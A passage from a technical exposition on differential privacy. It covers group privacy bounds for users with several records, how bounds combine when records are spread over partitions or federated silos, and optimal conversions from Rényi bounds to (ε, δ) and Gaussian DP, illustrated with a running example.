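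In *ULDP-FL*, Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) show how fast the bound grows in machine learning. They simulated a typical private training run with 100,000 steps, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5 and a sampling rate of 1%, then converted the results to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. One record had ε = 2.85, but the rule gave 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64, both too large to offer any useful protection. Doubling from 32 to 64 records raised ε by a factor of 5.4, close to the factor of 6 for a Rényi bound that grows linearly with its order.

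Kato and colleagues state the rule for a k-stable transformation, but Mironov states it for a 2^k-stable one, so anyone who copies it from Kato and colleagues' paper should check the exponent. For a user with four records, substituting k = 4 would give 81ε at order α/16. This bound is valid but far weaker than the 9ε at order α/4 that Mironov's version gives with k = 2.

### Adding square roots: the k² rule

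Under zCDP, the straight-line bound holds at every order, so one can choose the best p for each α instead of fixing p = 2. Suppose the steps from P to R and from R to Q have bounds ρ₁α and ρ₂α. Set p = 1 + ((α − 1)/α) · s for some s > 0. The first step then needs order α + (α − 1)s and the second needs order α(1 + 1/s). After substituting the two lines, the weak triangle inequality simplifies to

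D_α(P‖Q) ≤ α(1 + s)(ρ₁ + ρ₂/s) = α(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + sρ₁ + ρ₂/s).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(ρ₂/ρ₁), where sρ₁ and ρ₂/s both equal √(ρ₁ρ₂). This choice gives

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ α(√ρ₁ + √ρ₂)².

So the square roots of the ρ's add along the chain. If the first k − 1 records have the bound (k − 1)²ρα and the last has ρα, the square roots are (k − 1)√ρ and √ρ, and their sum is k√ρ. By induction,

a ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies D_α(P₀‖P_k) ≤ k²ρα for every α > 1.

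*Concentrated Differential Privacy* proves this rule for replacement neighbours, but the proof uses only the bounds on consecutive distributions, so the rule also holds for add-or-remove neighbours.

In the running example, multiplying the bound by k² = 16 raises it from 0.02α to 0.32α. The new bound is exact for Gaussian noise if all four records are in one part, because the count then shifts by 4 and its divergence is 4²α/(2 × 5²) = 0.32α. The square root of ρ is proportional to the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, and those distances add when the shifts go in the same direction. Chen and colleagues also state the corresponding rule for GDP, which multiplies μ by k.

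On a straight line, the power-of-two rule multiplies ρ by 6^c and the k² rule by 4^c, so the loss factor is 1.5^c. For the running example with different caps on the number of records per user, the bounds are:

| Records per user | Power-of-two rule | k² rule | Loss factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12α | 0.08α | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.72α | 0.32α | 2.25 |
| 5 (rounded up to 8) | 4.32α | 0.50α | 8.64 |
| 8 | 4.32α | 1.28α | 3.38 |
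| 32 | 155.5α | 20.48α | 7.59 |

A divergence bound that is 2.25 times too large requires 1.5 times as much noise. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.32α for users with four records, a data holder who relied on the power-of-two rule would add noise with standard deviation 7.5 instead of 5.

The k² rule also gives a rough limit on how many records per user a mechanism can protect. *Composable and Versatile Privacy via Truncated CDP* (Bun, Dwork and colleagues, 2018) takes ε = 1 as the limit of meaningful protection, which corresponds to ρ = 1/2. A mechanism with parameter ρ for one record stays within that limit for up to √(1/(2ρ)) records per user, or five in the running example.

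Fitzsimons points out that the proof needs bounds only along the one chain from D₀ to D_k, which matters when some steps are more private than others. To repair the release whose noise is proportional to the count, Fitzsimons adds Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation τ to the logarithm of the count plus a constant. With a constant of 1, adding a record to a count of n increases the logarithm by log((n + 2)/(n + 1)), and √ρ for that step is this increase divided by τ√2.

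From 9 to 13 sales, the four distances add up to log(14/10) = 0.336, so adding the square roots of the four divergences and squaring the sum gives the exact divergence between the noisy logarithms. Applying the k² rule to the largest of the four steps would replace the total distance with 4 × log(11/10) = 0.381. Because the divergence is proportional to the squared distance, the bound would be 28% too high. The largest step is still the right choice if it isn't known where on the curve the user's records fall.

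### Why a user's bound needs higher orders

A bound at order α limits the α-th moment of a likelihood ratio. The ratio for four records is the product of four ratios, each for changing one record. If all four tend to be large for the same outputs, as with Gaussian noise in one part, the product behaves like the fourth power of a single ratio, and its α-th moment behaves like the 4α-th moment for one record. A bound on only the low moments for one record therefore gives only a weak guarantee for a user with four such records.

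The induction behind the k² rule shows exactly which orders it needs. For four records, the last step of the chain uses order 4α, and the three before it use 4α − 1, 4α − 2 and 4α − 3. A user-level bound at order 2 therefore needs the record-level curve at orders 5, 6, 7 and 8. The same choices of p also work for a curve ε(α) of any shape and give

D_α(P₀‖P_k) ≤ the sum over j = 0, …, k − 1 of kα/(kα − j) · ε(kα − j).

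When ε(α) = ρα, every term equals kρα and the sum is k²ρα. When ε(α) is curved, the sum can be much smaller than the bound from a straight line drawn over the curve. For example, with Laplace noise of scale 4 and a user with four records in the part that uses it, the sum at order 3 is 0.84, and the true divergence is 0.75. The lowest straight line over the curve has slope 0.0288, which gives a bound of 16 × 0.0288 × 3 = 1.38. Mironov's rule gives 1.72, and the pure bound gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.

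Many mechanisms have a good bound only up to some order ω. Bun and colleagues call a mechanism (ρ, ω)-truncated CDP if ε(α) ≤ ρα for orders between 1 and ω. To give a bound at order α for k records, the k² rule needs the one-record bound at order kα, so the guarantee becomes (k²ρ, ω/k)-truncated CDP. The factor k² is the same as without a limit on the orders, but the upper limit falls from ω to ω/k, and no orders remain when k ≥ ω. *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025) uses this rule to prove a lower bound on the computation needed for private training, and has to assume that ω is large enough for the groups in its argument.

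For larger groups, Bun and colleagues prove a weaker bound that always leaves some order above 1. Let A = (1 + 1/(ω − 1))^k − 1. Then for k records,

D_α(P₀‖P_k) ≤ A(ω − 1)ωρ at order α = 1 + 1/A.

If an accountant provided the running example's curve only up to order 3, this would give a bound of 0.49 at order 1.25 for four records, modestly worse than the 0.40 from the full line. But A grows exponentially with k. For 20 records, the bound is 399 and holds only at order 1.0003, where the full line gives 8.

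The fall in the order is unavoidable in general. Consider five Gaussian distributions with the same centre, each with 1.5 times the variance of the next. By Fitzsimons's condition for a finite divergence between Gaussians of unequal variance, the divergence from each distribution to the next is finite below order 3. The first and last variances differ by a factor of 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06, so the divergence across all four steps is finite only below order 1.25. The bound from Bun and colleagues reaches the same order, so no general rule could reach a higher one.

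### Stored grids and steep curves

Accounting software often stores a curve at a fixed list of orders. Mironov suggests 13: eight orders from 1.5 to 6, the powers of two from 8 to 64, and infinity. This list gave almost the same bounds as the best possible order in a test that combined randomised response (reporting a yes-or-no answer truthfully only with some probability), Laplace noise and Gaussian noise over up to 100 rounds. The bounds in that test were for neighbouring datasets, which here differ in one record.

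For users with four records, the power-of-two rule turns the stored orders 8, 16, 32 and 64 into 2, 4, 8 and 16. The other finite orders are too low to use, and the bound at order infinity is infinite for Gaussian noise. For users with 32 records, only order 2 is left, and for users with 64, no stored finite order is high enough for the rule to apply.

Gaps in the list of orders also make the bound looser. A bound at order 5 for four records needs the divergence at orders 17 to 20, but nothing is stored between 16 and 32. The divergence never decreases with the order, so the value at 32 can safely replace all four. In the running example, this gives a user-level bound of 2.78, while the true value is 1.6.

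Interpolating between stored orders recovers most of the loss. By Hölder's inequality, (α − 1)D_α is convex in α, so a straight line between its stored values at 16 and 32 lies on or above it. Using that line gives 1.75. If the cap k is known in advance, an accountant can avoid the loss by computing the record-level curve at the orders kα, kα − 1, …, kα − k + 1 for each user-level order α of interest.

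A finer grid does not help if the curve rises steeply. Bun and colleagues work out such a case, a Gaussian mechanism that runs on a random fraction s of the records. At low orders, sampling multiplies the divergence by about s² because a given record may be left out. At high orders, the rare outputs that would reveal the record dominate the divergence, which is at least ρα − α/(α − 1) · log(1/s), so sampling reduces it by little more than a constant.

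With noise of standard deviation 5 and a 1% sample, the divergence for one record is about 0.000004 at order 2 but at least 1.38 at order 300. For a user with four records, the user-level bound uses the record-level value at order 300 only when its own order α reaches 75. For a user with 30 records, it uses that value at α = 10, and the derivation does not justify multiplying the small record-level value at order 10 by 900 instead.

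## Users whose records fall in several parts

The k² rule bounds the divergence for a user with four records by 0.32α, wherever those records lie. Suppose the ten parts are ten months of sales, and a customer buys one coffee in each of four months. Removing this customer changes each monthly count by at most 1, so every count on its own has a user-level bound of 0.02α. The true divergence for all ten counts together is 0.08α, because the customer appears in four of them. Although the months share no records, applying the maximum rule to the user-level bounds would give only 0.02α, which is too small.

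The months share no records, but they do share users. The maximum rule applies only when all but one of the factors in the ratio of densities cancel, and here four remain. For user-level neighbours, the rule therefore holds only if each user's records all lie in one part. Smith and colleagues' version for trade-off functions has the same limit, because their neighbouring datasets differ in only one row.

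This mistake is especially easy when the parts belong to different organisations. In cross-silo federated learning, organisations such as hospitals (the silos) train a model together without pooling their data. Each hospital can prove a privacy guarantee for its own patients, but a patient may visit several hospitals. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) avoids the problem by assuming that each person has at most one record across all silos. Kato and colleagues object that earlier work relied on combining record-level privacy inside each silo with group privacy, and that this combination does not cover users with records in several silos.

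Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's records, across all silos. They prove that if the release from each silo i is (ε_i, δ_i)-differentially private for the person's data there, the joint release is (Σε_i, Σδ_i)-differentially private. The largest pair (ε_i, δ_i) is not enough, because extra silos can weaken the guarantee. In their model, each silo reports through randomised response and an attacker tries to identify one person among n. The attack fails with few silos and succeeds once their number is well above a threshold of order (log n)/ε².

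### Adding the bounds over the parts

Let a user have k_i records in part i and k records in total, and let mechanism M_i be ρ_i-zCDP for one record. Write P and Q for the distributions of the joint output with and without the user. The noise is independent, so the joint divergence is again the sum of the divergences for the parts. Removing the user changes part i by k_i records, so the k² rule bounds its divergence by k_i²ρ_iα. Therefore

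D_α(P‖Q) ≤ α · Σ k_i²ρ_i.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove a more general theorem for zCDP, in which the squared distances between the old and new contents of the parts add up. The theorem also covers mechanisms that use earlier outputs.

Applying the maximum rule to single records first and group privacy afterwards gives k² times the largest ρ_i. The sum over parts never exceeds that bound:

Σ k_i²ρ_i ≤ ρ_max · Σ k_i² ≤ ρ_max · (Σ k_i)² = k²ρ_max.

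The second inequality holds because (Σ k_i)² contains every k_i² plus a term 2k_ik_j for each pair of parts. The two bounds agree only when all the user's records sit in one part and that part has the largest ρ_i. For the running example, the possible ways to spread four records give these values of ρ:

| Records in each part | Shortcut: largest user-level bound of any part (invalid) | Sum over parts | Maximum rule, then group privacy |
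|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3, 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2, 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The gap widens if the parts have different noise levels. Suppose one month's noise has standard deviation 2.5, so its ρ is 0.08, and a customer buys one coffee in that month and one in each of three other months, where ρ is 0.02. Adding the values gives 0.08 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.14, while taking the maximum and then applying group privacy gives 16 × 0.08 = 1.28.

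For Gaussian counts the sum is exact because ρ is proportional to the square of a straight-line distance. The ten counts form a point in ten-dimensional space, and removing a user moves that point by k_i along each axis i. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is Σ k_i². Group privacy instead uses the length of the path the point takes when the records are removed one at a time. Four steps of length 1 make a path of length 4, but if each step is perpendicular to the others, the endpoint is only 2 away from the start. In Gaussian differential privacy, the user's μ is √(Σ(k_iμ_i)²), which is 0.8 for four records in one part and 0.4 for four records in four parts.

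Spreading a user's records over several parts also lowers the orders at which the record-level curves are needed. The group privacy bound for part i uses the record-level curve at orders up to k_iα, while a chain through all k records uses orders up to kα. With one record in each of four parts, a user-level bound at order 5 uses the record-level curves at order 5 instead of orders 17 to 20. If the record-level bound holds only up to order ω, the user-level bound holds up to ω divided by the largest k_i, instead of ω/k.

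### Capping the records in each part

A user-level guarantee has to cover the worst user that the rules allow. If the shop limits customers to four records in total, someone may have all four in one month, and the guarantee is still ρ = 0.32. To get a lower figure, the shop must also limit the records in each part. With at most c records per user in any part, k_i² is at most c · k_i, and so

Σ k_i²ρ_i ≤ cρ · Σ k_i ≤ ckρ,

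where ρ is the largest of the ρ_i. A cap of one record per month gives 0.08, and a cap of two gives 0.16. The formula is slightly loose when c does not divide k. With c = 3 it gives 0.24, but the worst permitted split is three records and one, which costs 0.20.

The shop can use the gain to reduce the noise. If each customer contributes at most one record per month and four in total, noise of standard deviation 2.5 gives the same ρ = 0.32 that standard deviation 5 gives without the monthly cap. However, the shop discards the record of a customer's second coffee in any month, which can bias the counts.

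Sometimes the number of parts that can contain a user's records is already capped, so no data has to be discarded. *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West, 2022) considers a government agency that publishes one quality score for each hospital in a country, based on a year of overnight stays. A year has 365 nights, so a patient can appear in at most 365 of the hospital databases. If every score had ρ = 0.02 for one patient's data, adding over 365 hospitals would give 7.3, while the k² rule would give about 2,665. Even 7.3 is weak protection, but for any chosen guarantee, adding lets the agency use about 19 times less noise than the k² rule.

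Under replacement neighbours, two versions of a patient's year may involve entirely different hospitals, so as many as 730 scores can change. Likewise, if a customer's four purchases move to four other months, eight counts change by 1 and ρ is 0.16 instead of 0.08.

Hartmann and colleagues also accept caps based on an assumption, such as that a person visits at most three restaurants a day, or caps based on the data. For example, a store chain could find the largest number of branches that any customer used and treat that number as public. However, one customer who visits unusually many branches would then change the noise in the whole release, and the guarantee would not cover what that change reveals.

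### Dividing by user or by record

A data holder who controls the division can keep each user's records together, for example by assigning customers to ten groups by account number. Removing a user then changes only one part, so the maximum rule applies directly to user-level bounds. With at most four records per user, the joint guarantee is ρ = 0.32. This design requires a reliable identifier on every record and an assignment that stays fixed for each user, but it does not require a separate cap for each part.

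In another of Hartmann and colleagues' examples, a company has a database for each subsidiary and every employee works in exactly one subsidiary, so the maximum applies. The maximum would not hold for an employee who transferred during the year and appeared in two databases.

Keeping all of a user's records in one part works especially well if each part's release already limits a user's effect. If the shop publishes the number of distinct customers in each group, a customer changes one count by 1 however much they buy, and ρ is 0.02. If the parts are months instead, a customer who buys something every month changes all ten counts, and ρ is 0.2.

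Many questions, however, require dividing the records by a property such as month, shop or product. The data holder then needs to enforce both caps. Whoever holds a part can limit each user to c records by recognising repeat users within that part, but a total cap of k requires matching users across all the parts. Without a total cap, a user can have c records in each of m parts, and the bound on that user's privacy loss is mc²ρ. For ten months and one record per month, this is 0.2, which is less than the 0.32 from a total cap of four with no monthly cap.

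Errors in matching records to people weaken both designs. If a person has two accounts, both caps double for that person, and the bound ckρ becomes four times as large. The data holder must choose which of a user's records to keep based only on that user's own records. Otherwise, removing one user could change which records the data holder keeps for another.

In federated learning, the baseline method of Kato and colleagues limits each user to k records in total across all silos. It assumes that the silos have already matched their records and agreed on common user identifiers. Flags mark which records each silo may use, and they must stay the same in every training round. Kato and colleagues do not account for the privacy loss from producing the flags. Their guarantee takes the largest record-level bound of any silo and then applies Mironov's group privacy rule. This order is valid, but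 it ignores how each user's records are spread across silos. If each silo had the curve 0.02α and users had one record in each of four silos, the method would give 0.72α instead of 0.08α.

Another of their baselines is for silos that cannot enforce such a cap. It allows for every user being in every silo by multiplying the noise variance in each silo by the number of silos. Their preferred method gives each user a weight in each silo, with the user's weights adding up to 1. Each silo limits the size of the user's model update and multiplies it by the user's weight there. The user's total effect on the combined update then has a fixed limit, however many records or silos are involved.

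### When the spread makes no difference

Liu and Li note that under pure differential privacy, c_i records in silo i add c_iε_i to a user's privacy loss bound. With the same ε in every silo, the total for a user with k records is therefore kε, whether the records are spread across silos or all in one.

*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for bounded-range mechanisms. A mechanism has ν-bounded range if, for any two neighbours, all possible privacy losses lie in [−t, ν − t] for some t between 0 and ν. The main example is the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list and makes options with better scores exponentially more likely.

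The first theorem concerns a single ν-bounded-range mechanism. When k records change one at a time, the privacy losses of the steps add, and so do the lengths of the intervals containing them, so the mechanism has kν-bounded range for k records. In the second theorem, a fixed function maps each record to a part, and an independent ν-bounded-range mechanism runs on each part. If a user has k_i records in part i, the privacy loss for that part lies in an interval of length k_iν. The losses for the parts add, so the interval for the total loss has length ν · Σ k_i = kν, however the user's records are spread across the parts.

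In the running example, the privacy loss for one record has standard deviation 0.2. If a user's four records are all in one part, their losses depend on the same noisy count and rise and fall together, so the sum has standard deviation 0.8. If the records are in four separate parts, the losses are independent and partly cancel, so the sum has standard deviation only 0.4. Rényi bounds capture this cancellation because they reflect the typical variation of the loss, but a bound on the largest possible loss cannot, because the worst outcomes may still occur in all four parts at once.

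With Laplace noise of scale 4, for example, the pure differential privacy bound for a user with four records is the same wherever the records lie. But the Rényi divergence at order 3 is 0.75 if all four are in one part and 0.33 if each is in a different part.

The order of the calculation therefore matters for bounded-range mechanisms. Ganev and colleagues recall that the exponential mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = ν²/8, which is 0.02 at ν = 0.4, as in the running example. Four records have a range of 1.6 however they are spread across the parts, and converting that range gives ρ = 1.6²/8 = 0.32. If the four records are known to lie in four different parts, converting each part's range to ρ first and then adding gives 4 × 0.02 = 0.08.

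Ganev and colleagues use the partition theorem to account for private quantiles, the cut points that divide a numerical column into bands with roughly equal numbers of records. The algorithm uses the exponential mechanism to choose an approximate median, splits the data there, and repeats the process on each half. Given the cut points already chosen, each record's band depends only on that record. For a user with k records, all the choices at one level therefore have the same privacy bound as a single kν-bounded-range mechanism. The total privacy bound is the sum of the bounds for each level.

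Choosing seven cut points takes three levels, with one, two and four choices. For a user with four records, ν = 0.4 per choice gives ρ = 0.32 per level and 0.96 in total, whereas counting all seven choices separately would give 2.24. Spreading the user's records across parts cannot lower the bound for the first level, because the whole dataset is a single part there. At later levels, the user's four records may still fall in the same band.

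## Converting the user's Rényi bound to (epsilon, delta)

In the running example, group privacy gives the curve 0.32α for any user with up to four records. Most published guarantees are (ε, δ) pairs, so the data holder must choose δ and find the smallest ε that the curve supports. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives ε = 4.16 and a sharper one gives 3.67. If the data holder also uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian, ε falls to 3.39.

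### The standard formula

Let P and Q be the output distributions with and without the user. Mironov starts from the limit on how much likelier a telltale set of outputs S can become, which follows from Hölder's inequality:

P(S) = ∫_S [P / Q^((α−1)/α)] · Q^((α−1)/α) ≤ (∫_S P^α · Q^(1−α))^(1/α) · Q(S)^((α−1)/α).

The integral on the right is at most e^((α−1)ε(α)). Writing B for e^ε(α) · Q(S), we get P(S) ≤ B^((α−1)/α), and there are two cases:

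- If B ≤ δ^(α/(α−1)), then P(S) ≤ δ.
- If B is larger, then B^(−1/α) is less than δ^(−1/(α−1)). Since B^((α−1)/α) = B · B^(−1/α), it follows that P(S) ≤ e^ε(α) · δ^(−1/(α−1)) · Q(S).

Either way, P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ with

ε = ε(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The same argument works with P and Q swapped, because the Rényi bound holds in both directions.

The formula holds at every order, so the data holder can use whichever order gives the smallest ε. Low orders make the second term large, and high orders make the first term large. For a straight line ρα, the formula becomes

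ε = ρ + ρ(α − 1) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The last two terms have a fixed product, ρ log(1/δ), so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at α = 1 + √(log(1/δ)/ρ), and the result is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)).

With ρ = 0.32 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best order is 7.0 and ε = 0.32 + 2√(0.32 × 11.51) = 4.16. For a single record, with ρ = 0.02, the best order is 25 and ε is 0.98.

### Where the sharper formula saves

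The standard formula counts some outputs too heavily. An output y with privacy loss z ≥ ε has Q(y) = e^(−z) · P(y), so it adds P(y) − e^ε · Q(y) = P(y) · (1 − e^(ε−z)) to the smallest valid δ. This contribution is zero when z = ε and is close to P(y) only when z is well above ε. The smallest valid δ is therefore the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) over the random privacy loss Z.

The standard formula corresponds to replacing that weight with 1 whenever the loss exceeds ε, then bounding the resulting step by the exponential curve e^((α−1)(z−ε)). The exponential touches the step at z = ε, exactly where the true weight is zero. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, lower the exponential until it touches the true weight instead. This happens at z = ε + log(α/(α − 1)), where the true weight is 1/α, and it multiplies the bound on δ by

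(1/α) · (1 − 1/α)^(α−1).

At order 7 this factor is 0.057, so for the same ε, the bound on δ is about 18 times smaller. Solving for ε gives

ε = ε(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1) + log(1 − 1/α) − log(α)/(α − 1).

The last two terms are negative and together lower ε by 1.39 at order 2, 0.48 at order 7 and 0.10 at order 50. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues, 2020) credits the same bound to *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019), which proved it differently.

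For a straight line, setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives a simple condition for the best order:

ρ(α − 1)² = log(1/(αδ)).

The order appears on both sides of the equation, but repeated substitution solves it quickly. In the example, starting from an order of 7 gives 6.47 and then 6.49, where ε is 3.67.

### The best that one order allows

Asoodeh and colleagues found the optimal conversion from a Rényi bound at a single order. They asked how small the divergence can be for a mechanism that needs at least a given δ at a given ε, and showed that it is enough to check mechanisms with two possible outputs. Let one output have probability p with the user and (p − δ)/e^ε without. These probabilities make the mechanism need exactly δ at ε. Minimising its divergence over p gives

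ε + 1/(α − 1) · log min over δ < p < 1 of [p^α (p − δ)^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (e^ε − p + δ)^(1−α)].

If the user's bound ε(α) is below this value, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. If it is above, some mechanism with the same Rényi bound is not (ε, δ)-differentially private. The minimum has no simple closed form, but the expression in brackets is convex in p, so a computer can find the minimum numerically.

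In the running example, the optimal conversion at order 6.5 improves on the sharper formula by less than 0.00001. Canonne and colleagues implemented both and also found very similar results, but the optimal conversion was numerically unstable for small δ.

The difference matters when the divergence is close to zero. Suppose a privacy accountant gives only the bound 0.0001 at order 2, and δ is 10⁻⁴. The sharper formula gives ε = 7.82, and would give almost the same value even if the two output distributions were identical. Another simple bound from Asoodeh and colleagues for this case, log(1 + (e^((α−1)ε(α)) − 1)/(αδ))/(α − 1), gives 0.41.

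The better conversion also helps when an analyst uses the same data repeatedly. In a test of up to 1,000 Gaussian releases with σ = 20, sensitivity 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it lowered ε by up to 0.75 compared with the standard formula. For ε targets above 6, this allowed about 100 more releases.

### The exact Gaussian curve

The data holder in the example knows more than the Rényi curve. If all four of a user's records are in one part, μ is 0.8. The set that needs the largest δ contains every output whose privacy loss exceeds ε. Because Gaussian noise gives a normally distributed loss, the probability of this set is Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) with the user and Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) without, which gives the exact curve

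δ_μ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At ε = 3.39, the first term is 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, leaving δ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. No smaller δ would work for this user at this ε. A smaller δ is enough for users with fewer records or with records spread over several parts.

Steinke also gives a simpler bound that drops the second term, so δ is the probability that the loss exceeds ε. The table includes it to separate the two sources of error in the standard formula. The last column gives the noise each method would require to guarantee ε = 3.39 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

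| Method | ε at σ = 5 | σ needed for ε = 3.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 4.16 | 6.05 |
| Exact probability that the loss exceeds ε | 3.73 | 5.46 |
| Sharper formula | 3.67 | 5.36 |
| Exact Gaussian curve | 3.39 | 5.00 |

A data holder who uses the standard formula therefore adds 21% more noise than necessary. An earlier bound from *Concentrated Differential Privacy* gives 3.83, which is between the values from the standard and sharper formulas.

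The earlier steps matter at least as much as the choice of formula. With Mironov's power-of-two rule for group privacy, the user's curve would be 0.72α, and even the sharper formula would give ε = 5.84. If the shop limits each customer to one record per month, ρ falls to 0.08, and ε is 2.00 with the standard formula, 1.69 with the sharper one and 1.55 with the exact curve.

Evaluating the exact curve in floating-point arithmetic takes some care, because it involves multiplying a very large number by a very small one and then subtracting two nearly equal values. The blog *Ted is writing things* has a browser-based calculator for such conversions.

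### Why 3.67 cannot become 3.39

No better formula could get from the line 0.32α to 3.39, because some mechanisms satisfy that bound at every order and still need a larger ε. For example, suppose a mechanism only ever outputs "yes" or "no". It says "yes" with probability 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ if a certain user is in the data and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ if not. Its Rényi divergence is below 0.32α at every order above 1, in both directions. But at ε = 3.39 it needs

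δ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ − e^3.39 × 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵,

more than twice what the Gaussian mechanism needs. At δ = 10⁻⁵, it needs ε = 3.65. Every valid conversion from the line must therefore give at least 3.65, so the sharper formula is within 0.02 of the best possible answer.

A Rényi guarantee gives only an upper limit on the divergence at each order α, here 0.32α. The yes-or-no mechanism's divergence is close to this limit near order 6.5 but far below it elsewhere. At order 2, for example, its divergence is 0.003 and the limit is 0.64. The Gaussian mechanism reaches the limit at every order. If we knew that the divergence was exactly 0.32α at every order, the privacy loss would have to be Gaussian and the exact curve would apply, but we know only that the divergence is at most 0.32α.

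Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for trade-off functions in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*. They show that the best conversion combines the bounds from all orders, and that any tighter one needs information about the mechanism beyond its Rényi curve. Their conversion also uses orders between 0.5 and 1, which most accountants leave out. Those orders would not rule out the yes-or-no mechanism, because its divergence there is below 0.0002 and the line allows at least 0.16.

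So only someone who knows how the data holder produced the output can report an epsilon of 3.39. An auditor who knows only that the output satisfies 0.32-zCDP for each user should report 3.67.

### Orders that miss the minimum

Any order gives a valid guarantee, but a poor choice of orders can make ε considerably larger than necessary. The best order for a user is lower than for a record. When the Rényi bound is a straight line with slope ρ, the best order under the standard formula lies at a distance from 1 proportional to 1/√ρ. Group privacy multiplies ρ by k², so this distance shrinks by a factor of k. In the example, the best order falls from 25 to 7. If the data holder kept a grid of orders from 20 to 40 because it suited single records, the sharper formula would give the user ε = 6.80 instead of 3.67, with the minimum at order 20, the lowest in the grid. A minimum at either end of a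 grid is a sign that the grid should extend further.

Mironov's list has no orders between 16 and 32, and this gap also raises ε. The best user-level order is about 6.5, which requires the record-level curve at orders 23 to 26. Using the stored value at order 32 instead gives the best available ε, 3.90, at user-level order 8. For a single record, the gap raises ε by only 0.04.

Restricting the user-level orders to whole numbers makes little difference in the running example, where order 7 gives ε = 3.68. The restriction matters much more when only low orders are available. If the record-level bound holds only up to order 10, the user-level bound for four records holds only up to order 2.5. The sharper formula then gives ε = 10.77 at order 2, the largest whole-number order available, and ε = 7.35 at order 2.5.

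When k = 4, an accountant that computes the record-level curve only at whole orders can still give a user-level bound at order 2.5, because the group privacy sum uses the record-level curve at orders 7, 8, 9 and 10. The sum also needs only whole record-level orders at any other user-level order above 1 that is a multiple of a quarter.

### Choosing δ for users

δ is part of the guarantee, unlike the Rényi order. Mironov repeats the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of contributors. Otherwise the guarantee would permit a mechanism that publishes the full data of Nδ people on average.

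For a user-level guarantee, N is the number of users. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers with four records each and sets δ to a tenth of 1/N, so δ = 10⁻⁵. If it counted the 40,000 records instead, it would choose δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the sharper formula would give ε = 3.91 rather than 3.67. This mistake is safe, but the shop might add unnecessary noise to bring ε back down.

Other mistakes make δ too large. If the shop counted only the 1,000 customers in one of its ten parts, it would choose δ = 10⁻⁴, and a mechanism with that δ could expose one of the 10,000 customers on average. A δ proved for single records also does not automatically apply to users. If a mechanism publishes each record independently with probability δ, it exposes at least one of a user's four records with probability close to 4δ. Converting the user's Rényi curve avoids this problem because the resulting δ already applies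 to the whole user, whereas applying group privacy after the conversion increases δ.

The exact number of users may be private, since adding or removing a user changes it. The shop can set δ from a public upper limit instead. With a limit of 20,000 customers, δ would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ and ε would be 3.79. Even a δ of 10⁻⁶ would raise ε only to 4.06, so the shop can choose a generous limit without weakening the guarantee much.

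## Converting the user's Rényi bound to Gaussian differential privacy

For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2, so μ = √(2ρ). In the running example, the user's bound ρ = 0.32 gives μ = 0.8, which is exact for a user whose four records are all in one part. But an auditor who knows only that the release is 0.32-zCDP for each user can't claim 0.8, because some other mechanisms with the same ρ are easier to attack. The smallest μ that covers every 0.32-zCDP mechanism is 1.02.

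### Where μ = √(2ρ) fails

Binary randomised response takes one bit and reports it correctly with probability

σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and otherwise reports the opposite bit. The function σ(t) is the logistic function, while σ without an argument is still the standard deviation of the noise. The parameter t is the log-odds of a correct report. At t = 1, the report is correct 73.1% of the time.

Dong and colleagues' calculation of the Rényi divergence between the reports for the two possible bits simplifies to

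D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log[cosh(t(α − 1/2)) / cosh(t/2)].

The ratio D_α/α falls as the order rises, so the smallest valid ρ is the limit of this ratio as α falls to 1. In that limit, the divergence is the mean privacy loss. The loss is t when the report is correct and −t when it is wrong, so

ρ = t · σ(t) − t · (1 − σ(t)) = t · tanh(t/2).

At t = 1, ρ is 0.462 and √(2ρ) is 0.96. Randomised response is not 0.96-GDP, because 0.96-GDP would prevent any attacker from getting both error rates below 31.5%, and an attacker who believes the report has false positive and false negative rates of 26.9% each. For two bell curves, equal error rates of 26.9% require centres 1.23 apart, so μ must be at least 1.23. Chen and colleagues state that 1.23 is also enough.

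Dong and colleagues had already used randomised response to show that the rule fails. They proved that randomised response has a Rényi divergence of at most t²α/2, the divergence between N(0, 1) and N(t, 1), at every order α above 1. By this measure, the two normal distributions are at least as easy to tell apart as the two output distributions of randomised response. But for small t, the largest possible gap between an attacker's detection rate and false positive rate is about 0.50t for randomised response and only about 0.40t for the normal distributions, so a test can do better against randomised response.

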